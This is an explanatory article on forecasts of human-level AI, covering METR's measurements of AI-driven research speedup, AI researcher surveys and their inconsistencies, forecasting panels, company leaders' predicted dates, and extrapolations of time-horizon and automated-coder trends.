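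Staff estimates are a poor substitute for these measurements. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, more than six times METR's estimate for the company's progress. A researcher who writes experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them. People also judge their own speed badly. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because its own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

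### Able machines in unchanged offices

Employers can take years to use what a machine can already do. About four-fifths of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they still weren't using AI, so it could not have replaced anyone inside those firms. Researchers who studied one company point out that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only where firms also reorganised work and taught new skills. Even at the company they studied, where AI tools were free to staff, developers needed about nine months of use to double their output. Payroll figures from August 2026 therefore partly reflect what managers decided about older, weaker models.

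But AI can spread quickly without replacing the people who use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which tripled its staff in a year. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. Those agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer them.

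## When experts and forecasters expect human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, but they still don't.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like amateurs'. A forecaster who names a year that far off can attract interest now and will seldom have to answer for being wrong. But past failures don't show that the next prediction will fail. Forecasts of a computer chess champion, for example, were wrong for decades before one came true.

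### Forecasts that expected too little

More recently, some well-informed people have made the opposite mistake. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then founded a forecasting group, predicted year by year how AI would develop up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that he had got nearly all of it right so far. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't appeared. The blogger worked with Kokotajlo on his next forecast, so he isn't a neutral judge, though anyone can check the dates.

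In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what METR's 80 per cent time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

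An earlier round of the panel covered the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. OpenAI has since claimed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept the proof, the lower forecast will look much too cautious, although events with a 30 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

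METR's staff were surprised to find that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These cases make it unsafe to assume that every early date is hype. But most of them concern progress on measurable tasks over the next year or two, while Simon's mistaken prediction was about all human work.

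### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey took place in October, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its 2,778 participants had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. Other participants estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was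 a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116.

The two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because for both questions participants were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

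Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected society to have AI that is better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations". Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps none of them believed this. But the survey assigned the questions at random, and groups this large would normally have similar views, so the wording must have changed the answers. One plausible reason is that people given the occupation question had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before answering it. It is easier to imagine a machine failing at a surgeon's job than at "every task", which brings no particular difficulty to mind.

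Smaller changes of wording also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked others how likely it was within set numbers of years. The second group's answers have tended to imply later dates.

The median year also doesn't mean that most researchers expect the event by then. AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers, showing how the chance rises over time, and then averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so 2047 is the median year, although only one of them thinks the event is likely by then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the averaged curve instead of the median. After pooling the answers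 about tasks and occupations, it puts the chance that full automation will be feasible at 20 per cent by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before AI agents had attempted most of the freelance and office work that researchers have since tested them on. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, about 10 per cent, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median forecast was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap is still 56 years, and AI Impacts says the reason is unclear.

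| Survey year | Median year for every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The median year researchers gave for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier in eight years, mostly between 2022 and 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If researchers had always thought human-level AI was about the same distance away, the median would have moved about eight years later over that period.

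The sample may be biased in both directions. People who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. But Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Researchers at these companies see new models first and may expect faster progress.

The occupations question is more relevant to replacing human labour, and researchers' answers to it put the date much later. Someone planning pensions could cite the same survey as evidence that full automation will come within 20 years or that it will come after today's schoolchildren have retired. The gap shows that many AI researchers don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked.

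### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

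The institute then asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on all kinds of forecasting questions, also gave 80 per cent, and a median year of 2047.

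News reports that give 2050 as the experts' date leave out the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same method gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 60 per cent chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

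The limit on cost also means that AGI could arrive without ending paid work. A system that cost four times as much as an accountant could qualify as AGI, but few firms would replace their accountants with it.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give earlier dates for easier milestones. On 26 July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Each question lists tests that a single system must pass. The weaker one includes a conversation test and an old Atari video game. The other adds assembling a model car from its instructions, which requires some physical skill, something the institute's definition leaves out. No test on either list resembles holding every kind of professional job.

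### Dates from company leaders

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), his estimate was five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition than to OpenAI's.

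In April, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve. His date for human-level AI therefore depends partly on when he expects researchers to solve them, which trends in test scores cannot predict. He has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously, so his public statements are advocacy as well as forecasts.

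Another leader's predicted date has already passed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point AI agents were still failing nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk's prediction was therefore wrong, unless "intelligent" excludes most of the thinking people do at work.

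At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The leading agents still fail about four-fifths of those freelance projects.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

People can also forecast by continuing a measured trend. METR's 50 per cent time horizon was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it will take to get there is:

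t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(H / h)

Here h is the current horizon, H is the target and d is the horizon's doubling time. Since 167/16 is about 10.4, the horizon must double about 3.4 times to reach the target.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 22 months | March 2028 |

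The first and last rates come from METR's January 2026 figures. The four-month rate comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, which also gives a rate of four and a half months.

The starting point is uncertain as well. If the doubling time is four months, the low end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, gives a date of October 2027, and the high end, 55 hours, gives November 2026. For an employer who wants success 80 per cent of the time, the starting point is 3.1 hours and the wait would be about 23 months, until spring 2028.

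The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted slower progress than this trend implies. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If it doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, and even if it doubled only every 196 days, it would do so by August 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they did not calculate when the trend would reach eight hours.

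If the extrapolation is right and a model reaches 167 hours in 2027, it would complete half of a set of month-long tasks, nearly all in software, with clear instructions and scoring criteria. That would be remarkable, but it would not show whether the model could remember a new employer's routines or do physical work such as making a bed.

The curve also can't show at what horizon a model would equal a person. The AI Futures Project writes that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. A person's horizon has no obvious limit, because people can work on a problem for decades.

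In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the trend already misleads people about work inside AI companies. He compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. He finds that OpenAI's real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of task its systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts implied. Such a gap is plausible, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. But Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the fastest progress, and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

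### When AI might take over AI research

Some forecasters think the trend will speed up, because AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years, because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and would give a large advantage to the first company to automate it. AI companies also have more data about their own work than about anyone else's. The paper also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

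The AI Futures Project forecasts human-level AI in stages. At its first milestone, the "Automated Coder", a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition only compares AI alone with people alone. A company could reach the milestone and still keep its engineers, because engineers and AI together might do better than either alone.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It starts with the uplift, u, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The model assumes that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at regular intervals of d:

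t = d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1))

U is the uplift at which a company would prefer AI to its engineers. Kokotajlo's middle guesses were 2 for the starting uplift u, 20 for U, and five months for the doubling time d. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible figure, and using it would move the date to spring 2030. He was encouraged that two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured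 their existing views.

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, depicted AI programming without human help in 2027, though Kokotajlo says the group's timelines were already longer. By January 2026 the group expected this in the early 2030s, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

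Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then revised their forecasts again because of METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. With AI this capable, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029.

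They start from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up research that much until five months later. The forecast now depends largely on one investigation of one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

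In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report and treating a possibility as the default. These dates are not forecasts of AGI, since a system could do all of Anthropic's research without knowing how to run a hospital ward, although it might then help to build a system that did.

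### Whether present methods are enough

When human-level AI arrives depends on whether developers can reach it by improving current methods. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, and 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher with this view. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't acquire a good model of the physical world, and so can't predict the results of its actions well enough to plan as people and animals do. In September 2026 he still said that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants developers to train systems to predict what will happen in the world, for example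 from video, and he left Meta to start a company that does this. So he has a commercial interest in his opinion, as Hassabis has in his, though LeCun held it long before he had the company.

Thinking that AGI needs a breakthrough isn't the same as thinking it is far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it had no training. Of those who answered:

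- 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed
- 24.3 per cent expected it within two years
- 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years
- 52.4 per cent said it needed a fundamental breakthrough

The first three groups, who thought AGI was here or less than about five years away, make up 66 per cent of the researchers, and 52.4 per cent thought it needed a breakthrough. Those shares add up to 118.4 per cent, so at least 18 per cent must have held both views. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the overlap shows that the AAAI result doesn't imply a late date. Developers also no longer rely on scale alone, and people can disagree about whether models that reason at length and use tools count as a "current approach".

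### Why the dates differ

| Who | When they answered | What they were forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
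| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests | 2032 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | 2027 |

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasting different things. The earliest date is for automating a single profession, and the latest is for automating all occupations, including roofing and dishwashing. Someone could, without contradiction, expect automated AI research in 2028, AI that outperforms strong professionals at every desk job in 2040, and machines that can do every physical job some decades later.

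Hassabis and the institute's experts both had in mind a system that covers nearly all mental work, yet their dates are about twenty years apart, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. An early date helps Hassabis attract the investors, recruits and government attention he needs. He also sees unreleased models, and METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration was visible only in such models. Academic researchers have less to gain from an early date, but some would not welcome large companies making the researchers' methods obsolete. Superforecasters have the least at stake and the best general records, but human-level AI is unprecedented, and a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to it.

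The groups also use different methods. The AI Futures Project's forecasters build a model, publish its inputs and revise it every few months, so others can find mistakes in it. But a small change in one input can shift the forecast by years. Survey participants usually spend a few minutes on each question and don't have to give reasons, and the results can take almost two years to appear. The institute's panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its next round will show how much that report changed the experts' minds.

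Some of the dates also depend on research continuing unhindered. AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that science continues undisrupted, and Lifland and colleagues exclude any substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow the work, these dates could pass without human-level AI even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.
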